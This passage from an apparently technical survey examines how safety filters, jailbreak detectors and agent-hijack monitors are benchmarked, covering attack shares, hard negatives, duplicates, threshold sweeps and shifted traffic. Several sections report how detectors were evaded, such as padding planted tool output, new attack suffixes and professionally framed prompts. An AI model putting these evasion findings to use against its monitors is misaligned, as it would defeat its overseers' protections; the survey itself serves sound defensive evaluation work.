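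Abbasi and colleagues note that their audit was not a systematic review and may have missed relevant detectors. It also covers only detectors of hijacked agents, which read a record of actions, whereas most safety filters read a prompt or an answer. The audit does not estimate how often studies of prompt filters include adaptive attackers.

### Choosing attack families and making variants

After setting the share of attacks, the builder divides them among families. Copying the proportions in real traffic would leave rare families with few examples, so builders often set quotas. WildGuardTest has 22 to 31 disguised harmful prompts for each of its 13 named kinds of harm. The main test in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* has 1,012 attacks from five automated methods, with 100 in the smallest group and 312 in the largest.

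Quotas affect the overall hit rate. On those 1,012 attacks, a filter that missed only the smallest group would have a hit rate of 90%, while one that missed only the largest would have a hit rate of 69%. An attacker who can choose a method will use whichever one the filter misses, so the hit rate for each family is more informative than the average.

Builders then multiply the attacks by recombining their parts. Rao and colleagues disguised prompts for WildGuardTest with a method that extracts jailbreak tactics from real conversations and applies two to seven of them to each request. *SentryBench* (Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed, 2026) tests agents that handle emergency calls and public alerts. Of its 190 scenarios, 112 (59%) are adversarial. Each of these combines a real incident text, such as an emergency call transcript, with a known attack string and an instruction that serves the attacker's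 goal. Each incident text appears only once, but attack strings can recur.

Recombination can produce a large test from few original ideas, which the design effect corrects for. It can also leave repeated text that identifies the attacks. In AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents, Abbasi and colleagues found at least one of five fixed strings in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones. A detector could score almost perfectly on this benchmark by searching for those strings, but an attacker could defeat it by rewording them.

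Yusuf and colleagues used knowledge of their own detector to write attacks for SentryBench. They included some instructions that it would catch and others that it would miss, because they wanted a realistic gap in its coverage. The detector's hit rate on this benchmark therefore depends partly on how many instructions of each type they wrote.

Whether an attack counts as adaptive depends on the filter under test. The 1,012 attacks mentioned above include some that their makers optimized to evade LLaMA Guard, a widely used open filter. These attacks are adaptive for LLaMA Guard but part of a fixed attack set for the new detector in the same study, since nobody optimized them against it. The 17,297-prompt stream also contains attacks of this kind, and when the designers tested LLaMA Guard on it, they noted that these attacks lower its hit rate. Any comparison between the two detectors on these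 attacks favors the newer one.

In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues fix the goals and the method for judging success, but they do not prescribe an attack because the best attack may differ from one defense to another. They also keep an archive of prompts that others have used. They warn that prompts written against an undefended model give only a lower bound on how often the best attack would succeed.

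### Choosing benign requests

Most benign requests from ordinary conversation are easy for a filter, so test builders add hard negatives, which are benign requests that resemble harmful ones. For XSTest, Röttger and colleagues wrote 25 safe questions of each of ten types. One type uses words with both a harmless and a harmful meaning, another uses violent figures of speech, and a third asks about violence in video games. They then edited the safe questions slightly to make them unsafe, for example by changing a question about killing a computer process to one about killing a person. They included the unsafe questions because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score, but they say these questions are not a comprehensive test of safety.

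JailbreakBench pairs each harmful goal with a benign request on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a charity fraud with one to describe past charity frauds. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the benign requests are borderline and that companies might disagree about whether to refuse them. If a filter blocks one of these, the block counts as a false alarm, even though the filter's developer may have intended it.

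To build NotInject, Li and Liu ranked words by frequency in a collection of prompt injections and in a collection of benign prompts, then looked for words that ranked much higher among the injections. A language model and three human reviewers discarded words that had no real connection with attacks. The language model then wrote harmless sentences containing the remaining words, 113 with one of them, 113 with two and 113 with three. Li and Liu checked every sentence by hand.

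The four open-source prompt-injection filters that Li and Liu tested classified fewer than 60% of the sentences in NotInject correctly. Every sentence is benign, so the filters' false-alarm rates were above 40%. A filter that blocked nothing would score 100% on NotInject, so Li and Liu also measured hit rates on other data. Two other filters, LakeraGuard and LlamaGuard3, did well on NotInject but missed too many attacks.

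More recent filters wrongly block fewer NotInject sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite blocked 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and 12 of the 113 with three, while the study's own filter blocked none of the 339. It is hard to tell how much of this progress would extend to other hard negatives, because NotInject has been public since 2024 and developers can train on its vocabulary. *CAPTURE* (2025) describes filters whose training data includes harmless prompts built around NotInject's trigger words. Li and Liu kept NotInject out of their filter's training data to avoid an unfair evaluation.

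Test suite builders can also match attacks and benign prompts on a chosen property. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* used 1,012 benign prompts in its main test, selected to have the same perplexity distribution as prompts from three of the attack methods. As a result, a detector that used only the perplexity of the whole prompt did no better than chance on any of the six language models in the study. Matching is a good way to test whether a more complex detector improves on a simple one, but the false-alarm rate on matched prompts can't be used to estimate the rate on everyday traffic.

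Evaluators therefore have to report the proportion of hard negatives along with the attack share. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that, at a 2% attack share, one detector's precision was 0.117 when all the benign runs were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard negatives.

### Duplicates and the example of KDD Cup 99

Network intrusion researchers were using attack-heavy test sets long before language models. KDD Cup 99, a dataset made for a 1999 data-mining competition, became the most widely used test of systems that look for anomalies in network traffic. It comes from traffic that DARPA's contractors simulated for a 1998 evaluation. Each record has 41 features of one network connection and a label, either "normal" or the name of an attack. About 80% of the records are attacks.

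In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) counted how many records were exact duplicates.

| | All records | Distinct records |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, attacks | 3,925,650 | 262,178 |
| Training set, normal | 972,781 | 812,814 |
| Training set, attack share | 80.1% | 24.4% |
| Test set, attacks | 250,436 | 29,378 |
| Test set, normal | 60,591 | 47,911 |
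| Test set, attack share | 80.5% | 38.0% |

Most of the repetition comes from denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a computer with traffic. Two kinds, smurf and neptune, make up more than 71% of the test records. A detector that recognized only these two would still detect at least 88% of the attack records. It would miss attacks that give an intruder control of a machine, which are rare in the data but usually do more harm. Tavallaee and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who argued that nobody needs an anomaly detector to find smurf and neptune, because their volume makes them obvious.

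Tavallaee and colleagues tested how difficult the records were by training seven standard machine-learning methods three times each, on different samples of 50,000 records. All 21 classifiers correctly labeled the same 98% of the training records and 87% of the test records. Because every method got so many of the same records right, published accuracies were all high and close together, and the differences between them meant little.

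Repeated records could also make a method look worse than it was. One of the seven methods, a support vector machine, was only 65% accurate on the original test set. It had mislabeled one of the most frequent records, and each copy counted as another mistake. It was the only method that did better on the revised test set, where that record appeared once.

To make the revised dataset, NSL-KDD, Tavallaee and colleagues removed all exact repeats from the original, then sampled the remaining records by difficulty, keeping a smaller fraction of the larger difficulty groups. They kept 10,694 of the 64,468 distinct test records that all 21 classifiers had labeled correctly, and 585 of the 589 that at most five had. The final test set has 22,544 records, and the easiest group makes up 47% of it, down from 83% of the distinct records.

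This made NSL-KDD better at separating good detectors from bad ones, but the sampling reflects how difficult the records were for seven particular methods, and accuracy on the dataset does not estimate accuracy on any real network. The University of New Brunswick, which published the dataset, acknowledges that it "may not be a perfect representative of existing real networks" but recommended it because few public alternatives existed. Research on malware detection has had related problems. Abbasi and colleagues cite TESSERACT, a 2019 study of malware classifiers, as showing how biased splits between training and test data inflate results.

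A builder should remove duplicates if the test is meant to measure how many different attacks a filter can recognize, because repeats add nothing and distort the average. Duplicates belong in a test meant to predict how many requests the filter will block during a flood, because real floods contain them. Removing duplicates also changes the attack share, as it did in KDD Cup 99, so a builder who sets the share before removing them will end up with a different one.

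Removing exact copies also leaves paraphrases and other near-copies in place. Zizzo and colleagues removed duplicates between datasets as well as within each one, which matters because people who build prompt sets borrow from one another. For example, 45 of the 100 harmful goals in JailbreakBench come from earlier collections. When sets overlap like this, a filter's good results on several of them may partly reflect the same prompts counted more than once.

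### Ordering the requests and fixing the threshold

Request order does not affect a filter that scores each request separately against a fixed threshold. The detector tested on the 17,297-prompt stream works this way, so shuffling the prompts would not change any of its decisions.

The order of records matters when a filter's scores or thresholds depend on recent traffic. Some features in KDD Cup 99 count connections to the same computer over the previous two seconds or the previous 100 connections, so the same connection can have different feature values during a flood. The attacks also come in long runs. One group of researchers divided the data into ten parts of about 490,000 records each and found only smurf attacks in four of them and almost nothing but neptune attacks in a fifth. Shuffling the records first would have made every part about 80% attacks. A filter with a self-adjusting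 threshold would face a sudden flood in the original order, but a constant, high share of attacks after shuffling.

The last step is to set the threshold, and it matters whether the builder did this before or after seeing how the filter scored the test data. Lin and colleagues used the vendors' recommended thresholds to keep their own expectations from influencing the choice. At the recommended 0.7, the Perspective API found only 2.7% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat. But when they used the same service with a cutoff of about 0.04 to choose which messages people should read, they estimated from a trial that it missed one toxic message in 48, so the scores contained useful information that was lost at the recommended threshold.

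Another method is to tune the threshold on one part of the data and test on the rest. The main test of the entropy-based detector split the prompts into five parts. The threshold with the best F1 on four parts was tested on the fifth, and this was repeated for each part, so the filter's scores on the held-out prompts could not influence the threshold. But every part contained the same attack methods in the same proportions, and half of the prompts were attacks, so the procedure tested the threshold on new prompts from a familiar mix. A separate analysis left out one attack method at a time to see how the detector handled unfamiliar ones.

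The designers chose the threshold for the 17,297-prompt stream by testing a range of thresholds on that same stream. They used the new detector to decide which prompts to send to LLaMA Guard, a slower filter, and looked for a threshold that reduced calls without lowering F1. The threshold with the highest F1 reduced calls by 22.3%. Among thresholds with the same F1 after rounding to two decimals, the largest reduction was 42.2%. Both figures are correct for that stream, but an operator would have to choose a threshold before knowing which future requests were attacks. Similarly, a developer can only claim that one threshold worked across several attack mixes if they fixed it before seeing the results on any of them.

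### Why developers use attack-heavy tests

One good reason for test suites to include far more attacks than real traffic does is that measuring a hit rate takes a lot of attacks. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that commonly used jailbreak datasets have only 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often test on as few as 40 or 50. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence range for the true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, too wide to tell many competing defenses apart. Collecting more attacks from natural traffic is slow, because at the rate in ToxicChat a builder would have to search about 57,000 messages to find 1,000 jailbreaks.

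Beyer and colleagues also complain that the prompts in popular datasets, including XSTest, are short and repetitive in structure, which limits how much adding more of them can help.

Rare attack families need oversampling too. If attacks are 2% of traffic and one family is 1% of attacks, a random sample of a million requests will contain about 200 examples of that family. A high overall attack share does not guarantee enough examples of every family. Four-fifths of KDD Cup 99 is attacks, but the most dangerous kinds of attack are still scarce in it.

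A flood can also test whether a system keeps up with the load. In the study with the 17,297-prompt stream, LLaMA Guard took 0.55 seconds per prompt on one high-end graphics processor, so the whole stream would take more than two and a half hours. If requests arrive faster than a filter can score them, the operator has to add hardware, make users wait or let some requests through unchecked. A load test therefore needs a schedule of arrivals that includes benign requests, because they wait in the same queue as the attacks. The prompt sets discussed here are labeled lists, and letting a filter work through a list at its own pace does not test whether it can keep up.

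None of these sets is a standard benchmark for adversarial floods. Such a benchmark would have to specify the share of attacks, their number and how often they repeat, the benign traffic, and the order in which requests arrive. Zizzo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no benchmark suite existed specifically for guardrails, their term for filters and similar defenses. Two developers who each report that a filter withstood a flood of 80% attacks may therefore have run very different tests. One may have sent thousands of copies of a few old jailbreaks among easy questions, and the other hundreds of distinct attacks among hard negatives.

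## Experiments that change the traffic and keep the threshold

A developer can test whether a threshold is stable by setting it on one dataset, freezing it, and measuring the hit rate and false-alarm rate again on different traffic. How to interpret the result depends on how the new traffic differs. Some tests change only the share of attacks. Others change the kind of benign request, or take all the data from a new source, which usually changes the attacks as well.

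Abbasi and colleagues found no study in their audit that varied the attack share alone. They examined all three changes with one set of detectors, which read the record of an AI agent's tool calls after a session ends and estimate whether an attacker hijacked the agent. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and kept the threshold that flagged 80% of the hijacked sessions in the training data. The test set held 831 hijacked sessions, 600 ordinary benign ones and 225 hard negatives.

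Most of the results below concern two of these detectors, a logistic regression and a GRU. The logistic regression adds up weighted features, which are how often the agent called each tool and ten measures of behavior, such as the number of calls and the length of the text the tools returned. The GRU is a small neural network that reads the calls in order.

Studies of this kind usually summarize a detector by its AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so if every score rises by the same amount, it stays the same even though many more benign requests now cross the threshold.

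### A different share of attacks

The logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.879. At its threshold it flagged 77.1% of the hijacked sessions and 19.2% of the rest. If attackers hijacked 2% of all sessions, its precision would be 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The GRU had an AUROC of 0.936 and would have a precision of 0.238 at the same 2% rate.

These figures come from the precision formula. In an earlier version of the study, Abbasi and colleagues instead removed attacks from the test until they made up the right share. That made the confidence interval for the logistic regression 2.46 times as wide, and it could not reveal anything new about the detector, because it used a subset of the same scores.

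The number of requests per minute can affect a filter's results even when the attack share does not. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, tested software that checks the messages an AI agent sends. The test used 40,000 attacks and 40,000 harmless items, in four categories. A version that checked only the content blocked none of the harmless items. Another version, which added a monitor for unusual behavior, blocked between 85% and 100% of them in each category. The monitor treats 60 requests a minute from one sender as suspicious, and the test sent about 250 items a second.

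Metere considers this correct behavior at an abnormal speed, which is reasonable. But it means the content filter's false-alarm rate of zero did not describe the whole system during a flood. The effect on benign users in a real flood would depend on whether the monitor can tell them apart from the attackers.

### Different benign requests

At the same threshold, Abbasi and colleagues' logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions, 38.7% of hard negatives and 21.8% of sessions in which an attack had failed. At a 2% attack share, its precision was 0.117 when the rest of the traffic was all ordinary benign sessions and 0.039 when it was all hard negatives, although the hit rate was 77.1% in both cases. Switching to hard negatives lowered precision as much as a fall in the attack share from 2% to about 0.6% would have.

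Hard negatives are difficult by design, but a threshold can also fail when the new benign requests are simply more typical of real users. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors with four open language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of benign prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. Then they applied it to benign user messages from ToxicChat. One detector, MTK, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded 5%.

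When a threshold is set on only 200 prompts, chance alone could push the false-alarm rate to about 9%, but most of the rates on ToxicChat were higher. The size of the calibration set does not explain the gap either, since MTK had fewer false alarms when Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated it on an equally small sample of ToxicChat.

They then reset the thresholds on real users' messages, which brought the false-alarm rates close to 5%. With the language model Llama-2, MTK's average hit rate across twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The 96.5% came from a threshold that would have blocked almost a quarter of the benign ToxicChat messages.

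*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guardrails based on text similarity, tests a larger change. The threshold flagged none of 192 benign replies from either of two models during calibration, and none in a test that reused the same task templates. With new templates and new source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 (36%) from the other. By the 3/n rule, a clean result on 192 independent items is compatible with a false-alarm rate of at most 1.6%, but the rule assumes items from the same source, and the new test didn't meet that assumption.

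### Unfamiliar tools and new benchmarks

A detector may rely on clues that have little to do with attacks, and lose them when all the data comes from a new source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained classifiers on a language model's internal states. One classifier had an AUROC of 0.996 when training and testing both included examples from every dataset, but 0.912 when Fomin held out a whole dataset at a time. Across the four main language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

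Eleven of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so a classifier can label their prompts correctly just by recognizing the dataset. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Datasets with both kinds of prompt also had large gaps, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the gaps.

Abbasi and colleagues changed the source of the traffic in smaller steps. They first hid the names of some or all of AgentDrift's 103 tools at test time and left the sessions otherwise unchanged, because agents often get new tools. With the thresholds held fixed, hiding every name raised the logistic regression's false-alarm rate from 0.192 to 0.657 and the GRU's from 0.045 to 0.737.

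The logistic regression's ranking degraded much less than its threshold, with AUROC falling from 0.879 to 0.787. This happened because a session without any known tool has a count of zero for every tool, and the classifier turns these zeros into a constant that raises the score. In tests that held out a whole field of work, such as medicine or banking, along with all its tools, the constant multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by about five to seven compared with an average training session. Every session in the new field got the same increase, which left their order unchanged but pushed many benign sessions over the threshold.

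Abbasi and colleagues fixed this particular failure by randomly hiding tool names during training as well. The GRU's false-alarm rate then stayed between 0.053 and 0.070 no matter how many names they hid at test time.

A detector without this flaw still had trouble with new fields. It represents each step as a point positioned by the meaning of its text, so it can place a new tool name near similar ones. When Abbasi and colleagues held out medicine, coding and web browsing, its false-alarm rate was 0.046, 0.049 and 0.106 respectively, compared with 0.001 on familiar fields. On banking and e-mail, its hit rate fell instead, from 0.796 in the standard test to 0.345 and 0.620. Lowering the threshold would have caught more attacks in banking and e-mail but raised more false alarms in the other three fields.

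The largest change in traffic was the move to a second benchmark, AgentDojo, with 2,294 hijacked and 392 benign sessions. No detector trained on AgentDrift was better than chance at ranking the hijacked sessions above the benign ones. The logistic regression flagged 22.5% of the hijacked sessions and 22.4% of the benign ones. Its false-alarm rate on AgentDrift had been 19.2%, so in traffic with few attacks, an operator who monitored only how often it raised an alert would have seen a nearly stable rate even though the detector had stopped working.

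A detector based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift but flagged nothing on AgentDojo. Detectors of the same types reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so its sessions contain usable signals. Abbasi and colleagues can't say which of the many differences between the benchmarks caused the failure.

AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, transferred better. It asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, and Abbasi and colleagues trained it on neither benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, its standard decision rule flagged 88.3% of hijacked sessions on AgentDojo and 87.4% on AgentDrift. But it also flagged 3.8% of benign sessions on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift. At a 2% attack share, these rates give a precision of 0.320 on AgentDojo and 0.054 on AgentDrift, a difference that comparing only hit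 rates would miss. Hard negatives, which make up 27% of the benign sessions in the AgentDrift test, may explain part of it.

### Newly written attacks

The attacks can also change while the defender's data stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set thresholds for three released prompt-injection detectors so that each would flag about 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset. When tested on other kinds of attack at the same thresholds, the detectors missed between 1% and 97% of them. All three had trouble when instructions hidden in documents changed what the model did without asking for anything harmful.

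The calibration set had only 399 benign prompts, so about four of them determined each threshold. But a more precise threshold would not have helped much, because the attacks that the detectors missed scored far below it. On average, the detectors gave these attacks less than about a 1% probability of being attacks.

Tehabsim and colleagues isolated the effect of an attack's suffix. They built 850 prompts from different harmful requests, each with a suffix taken from a published attack and not designed to evade MTK. With Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts, but 96.9% of the same prompts without the suffix, at the same threshold. With Mistral, it caught nearly all of them either way.

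In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, on 1,445 prompts, some public and some new. Young used each model's own verdict, so the threshold was the one its developer had built in. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy. It classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

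Young wrote 145 new prompts for the study, 135 harmful and 10 benign. Many placed a request in a professional setting. The two largest groups were 47 prompts presented as research and 28 presented as business. Others used social engineering, tried directly to override instructions, or fell near the edge of what a policy forbids.

Accuracy is hard to interpret here because the share of attacks changed along with the attacks themselves. By Young's totals, 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. (The counts listed for the sources add up to 1,545, but leaving out the 100 benign prompts from JailbreakBench gives the stated total of 1,445.) Young's overall rates for harmful and benign prompts make it possible to roughly separate the two changes. The ranges in the last two columns cover every possible result on the ten new benign prompts.

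| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts classified correctly, public | Harmful prompts classified correctly, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy reflects a real drop in detection, from about nine in ten harmful prompts in public collections to about a third of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B also lost 26 points of accuracy, but it caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Its accuracy fell mainly because the new set had so few benign prompts for it to classify correctly.

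Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts in training, but notes that the study cannot prove this. The new prompts may also be harder for other reasons, since they reflect the kinds of attack that Young expected to succeed and some of their labels are debatable. One new prompt asks which security measures protect against social engineering, and a filter could reasonably allow that. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 points, far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's result. Young sent each prompt to each model once and did not revise any in response to the verdicts, so even this large fall came from a fixed attack set.

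Metere's 80,000-item test is an extreme case of testing a filter on familiar attacks. The software's content checks look for fixed patterns, such as the format of a password or access key, and the test's templates generated attacks from the same patterns. (One category tested forged log entries instead of message text.) The hit rate was 1.000 in every category. There were no false alarms among the 40,000 harmless items, but these came from only four templates, so the result is much weaker evidence than it would be with 40,000 varied items. Metere describes the test as a check that the filter covers the attacks it was built for, not as proof that it will catch others.

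To test that, Metere asked ten language models to write the attacks, and again reports a hit rate of 1.000 for the models that cooperated. But the test counted a message as an attack only if the filter blocked it or it matched a second, broader list of patterns, so the hit rate excludes any attack that the filter and the list both missed. In the category for leaked secrets, the filter blocked between 38% and 82.5% of the attacks requested from four of the models. Some of the messages were refusals or contained nothing resembling a secret, so these percentages aren't hit rates.

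Metere then added a few patterns and repeated the test with the same four models. The filter blocked 295 messages out of 400, compared with 257.5 before (half of a count over two channels). If the additional messages were real attacks, the original filter caught at most about 87% of the attacks. The reported hit rate was 1.000 both times, because each newly blocked message was also counted as an attack.

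### The same text with an updated model

Some filters take as input a language model's embedding of a text, which is a long list of numbers that represents the text inside the model, instead of the text. The model has to compute the embedding anyway, so these filters need little extra computation. But when a developer updates the model, the same text can get a different score.

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic. They then simulated a change in traffic by adding random noise to the embeddings of the test comments, and left the classifier unchanged. AUROC started between 0.85 and 0.90 and fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored it could easily have missed the failure. The classifier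 made 72% of its mistakes with a confidence above 0.8.

The noise that did this damage turned the smaller embeddings by about 31°, although Sahoo and colleagues describe it as a rotation of about 1°. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions, so its total length was about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, added to an embedding of length 1. A single step of length 0.02 in one direction would give a rotation of about 1°. Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they moved all embeddings larger distances in one fixed direction. This is surprising, because such a move changes every score by nearly the same amount and should hardly affect the ranking. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from their simulation.

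Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used real updates and found a different pattern. They trained a filter on one version of a public language model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied both to the next version. Across 18 such comparisons, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one. The largest increase, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from switching from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions.

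In the one case where false alarms fell by more than half, the hit rate dropped from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. The real updates left the ranking almost intact but shifted the scores relative to the threshold, and a check based on AUROC would miss that shift. Shire and Kim could detect most of the failures by running stored benign prompts through the new model and checking their scores. This requires no new labels, but it measures only how the filter treats benign prompts.

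### Text that the attacker writes

Abbasi and colleagues also tried a change that an attacker could make deliberately, whereas none of the earlier changes was an attempt to get past the filter being tested. In AgentDrift, tools return shorter texts in hijacked sessions, probably because of how the language model generated the data. The detectors therefore learned to treat long texts as a sign of a benign session. But an attacker who plants instructions in a tool's output also controls its length.

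When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the planted text in every hijacked session, the hit rate fell from 0.771 to 0.033 for the logistic regression, from 0.682 to zero for the GRU, and from 0.796 to 0.531 for the detector based on text meanings. They measured only the scores, not whether the longer text would still hijack an agent. The weakness is specific to the training data. On AgentDojo, where hijacked sessions have slightly longer texts, padding raised the logistic regression's hit rate a little.

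The table compares these results for the logistic regression, with the threshold always set by the same rule on AgentDrift training data. For the AgentDojo test, Abbasi and colleagues retrained the regression on a larger part of AgentDrift.

| What changed | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the attack share | 0.771 | 0.192 |
| Benign sessions all ordinary | 0.771 | 0.118 |
| Benign sessions all hard negatives | 0.771 | 0.387 |
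| All sessions from AgentDojo | 0.225 | 0.224 |
| Planted text lengthened | 0.033 | 0.192 |

A developer who varied only the attack share would have found the first row's rates whether attacks made up 1% of sessions or 99%, and could not have predicted the other four rows from them. A developer has to change the content to learn how a filter handles changed content, and a good result is evidence only about the changes tested. An attacker who knows the filter can look for a change that the test left out.

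## Experiments that move the threshold and keep the traffic

A threshold sweep takes little compute because the filter scores each test item only once. The evaluator stores the scores, then counts how many attacks and how many benign requests reach each candidate threshold.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* stored one answer from the language model for each of 970 prompts, along with the filter's scores, and reconstructed the results for every setting from those records. Abdulkadir instead generated new answers for each of 48 settings. With no added safety instructions, malware requests succeeded 44% of the time at a threshold of 0.5 and 38% of the time at 0.8. With stored answers, the rate could not have fallen, because a higher threshold can only let more through. The difference is three prompts out of 50, and random variation in the model's answers probably explains it.

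Some guard models give only a verdict, so the evaluator needs another source of scores to sweep the threshold over. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local language contexts, uses the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its verdict. Such scores can be too extreme to be useful. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before it decides, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. A sweep of this guard would be nearly flat, because moving the threshold changes the verdict on almost no items, but an operator also could not tune it. When Na allowed it to flag only 1% of benign items, its hit rate fell to about a tenth of its previous level.

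### Why a sweep goes flat

Evaluators usually judge stability by the width of the plateau, the range of thresholds over which F1, the hit rate or the false-alarm rate stays within a chosen margin.

Let a(s) be the density of attack scores, so that a(s)ds is the fraction of attacks scoring between s and s + ds. The hit rate at threshold t is the fraction of attacks that score t or more:

H(t) = ∫ₜ¹ a(s) ds, and therefore H′(t) = −a(t)

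As the threshold rises, the hit rate falls with a slope equal in size to the density of attack scores at the threshold, and the false-alarm rate does the same with the density of benign scores. On a finite test set, raising the threshold from one value to another lowers the hit rate by exactly the fraction of test attacks that score between the two values.

A flat hit rate therefore means few of the test attacks score in that range, though other attacks still could. If none of 218 test attacks scores in the range, then by the 3/n rule, up to 1.4% of attacks from the same source could still score there. The rule gives no limit for attacks from elsewhere.

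F1 can stay flat as the threshold moves, even where many requests score close to the threshold. F1 equals twice the number of blocked attacks, divided by the number of all attacks plus the number of all blocked requests. When the threshold rises, the filter releases some requests that it used to block, and F1 stays the same if attacks make up a fraction F1/2 of them. At an F1 of 0.92, that is 46%. A flat F1 may therefore come from the score range where the filter is worst at telling attacks from benign requests.

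The width of a plateau also depends on the scale of the scores. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark of prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) improved one detector's calibration by shrinking its scores toward 0.5, which left the order of the prompts unchanged. By their formula, a plateau spanning 0.10 to 0.90 would shrink to about 0.25 to 0.75, although every prompt could still get the same decision. Comparing the widths of two filters' plateaus is therefore not very informative.

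### The SelfGuard sweep

Jing and colleagues published F1, precision and hit rate for SelfGuard at five thresholds. The counts and false-alarm rates in the table follow from those figures if the test had 218 attacks and 218 benign items. Their benign test set has 218 items, and the table's counts reproduce every published figure to four decimals.

| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Benign items blocked | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
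|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 218 | 74 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.747 | 0.855 |
| 0.35 | 218 | 38 | 1.000 | 0.174 | 0.852 | 0.920 |
| 0.40 | 214 | 30 | 0.982 | 0.138 | 0.877 | 0.926 |
| 0.45 | 200 | 12 | 0.917 | 0.055 | 0.943 | 0.930 |
| 0.50 | 150 | 2 | 0.688 | 0.009 | 0.987 | 0.811 |

Jing and colleagues based their claim of low sensitivity on thresholds from 0.35 to 0.45, where F1 changes by only 0.01. Over the same range, missed attacks rise from 0 to 18 and the false-alarm rate falls by two-thirds. F1 barely reflects these changes because 18 of the 44 items that score in this range are attacks. This share, 41%, is close to the 46% that would keep F1 exactly level.

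Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.50 releases 60 items, and 50 of them are attacks, nearly a quarter of all the attacks in the test. The sweep has no thresholds between these two, so it can't show whether the hit rate falls gradually or drops just above 0.45.

This matters because 0.45 has the best F1 in the table, and a developer aiming for it could easily set the threshold slightly too high. For tests that need a fixed threshold, Jing and colleagues choose it using 60 benign and 60 harmful examples, a small sample for locating a threshold precisely. They also sensibly advise lower thresholds where safety is critical and higher ones where false alarms would annoy users, but this advice means that the choice of threshold matters.

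The F1 plateau also depends on attacks making up half of the test. If they made up 2% and the hit rates and false-alarm rates stayed the same, F1 would rise from 0.19 at a threshold of 0.35 to 0.40 at 0.45 and about 0.64 at 0.50, though the last figure is rough because it rests on two false alarms. At an 80% share, 0.35 would give the highest F1 of the five thresholds. The threshold that minimizes expected loss also falls as the attack share rises.

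### Easy attacks make a threshold look stable

The Jev study tests the same filter on two sets of harmful prompts. Jev is a model that returns a probability for a question the developer writes, in this case whether a prompt is harmful. One set is AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, most of them blunt. The other is the 200 unsafe questions from XSTest. The average score was 0.98 for AdvBench, 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest questions and 0.14 for the safe ones.

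The study's counts make it possible to compare the filter's decisions at two thresholds:

| Prompts | Blocked at 0.50 | Blocked at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 517 (99.4%) | 510 (98.1%) |
| XSTest, unsafe (200) | 181 (90.5%) | 151 (75.5%) |
| XSTest, safe (250) | 24 (9.6%) | 1 (0.4%) |

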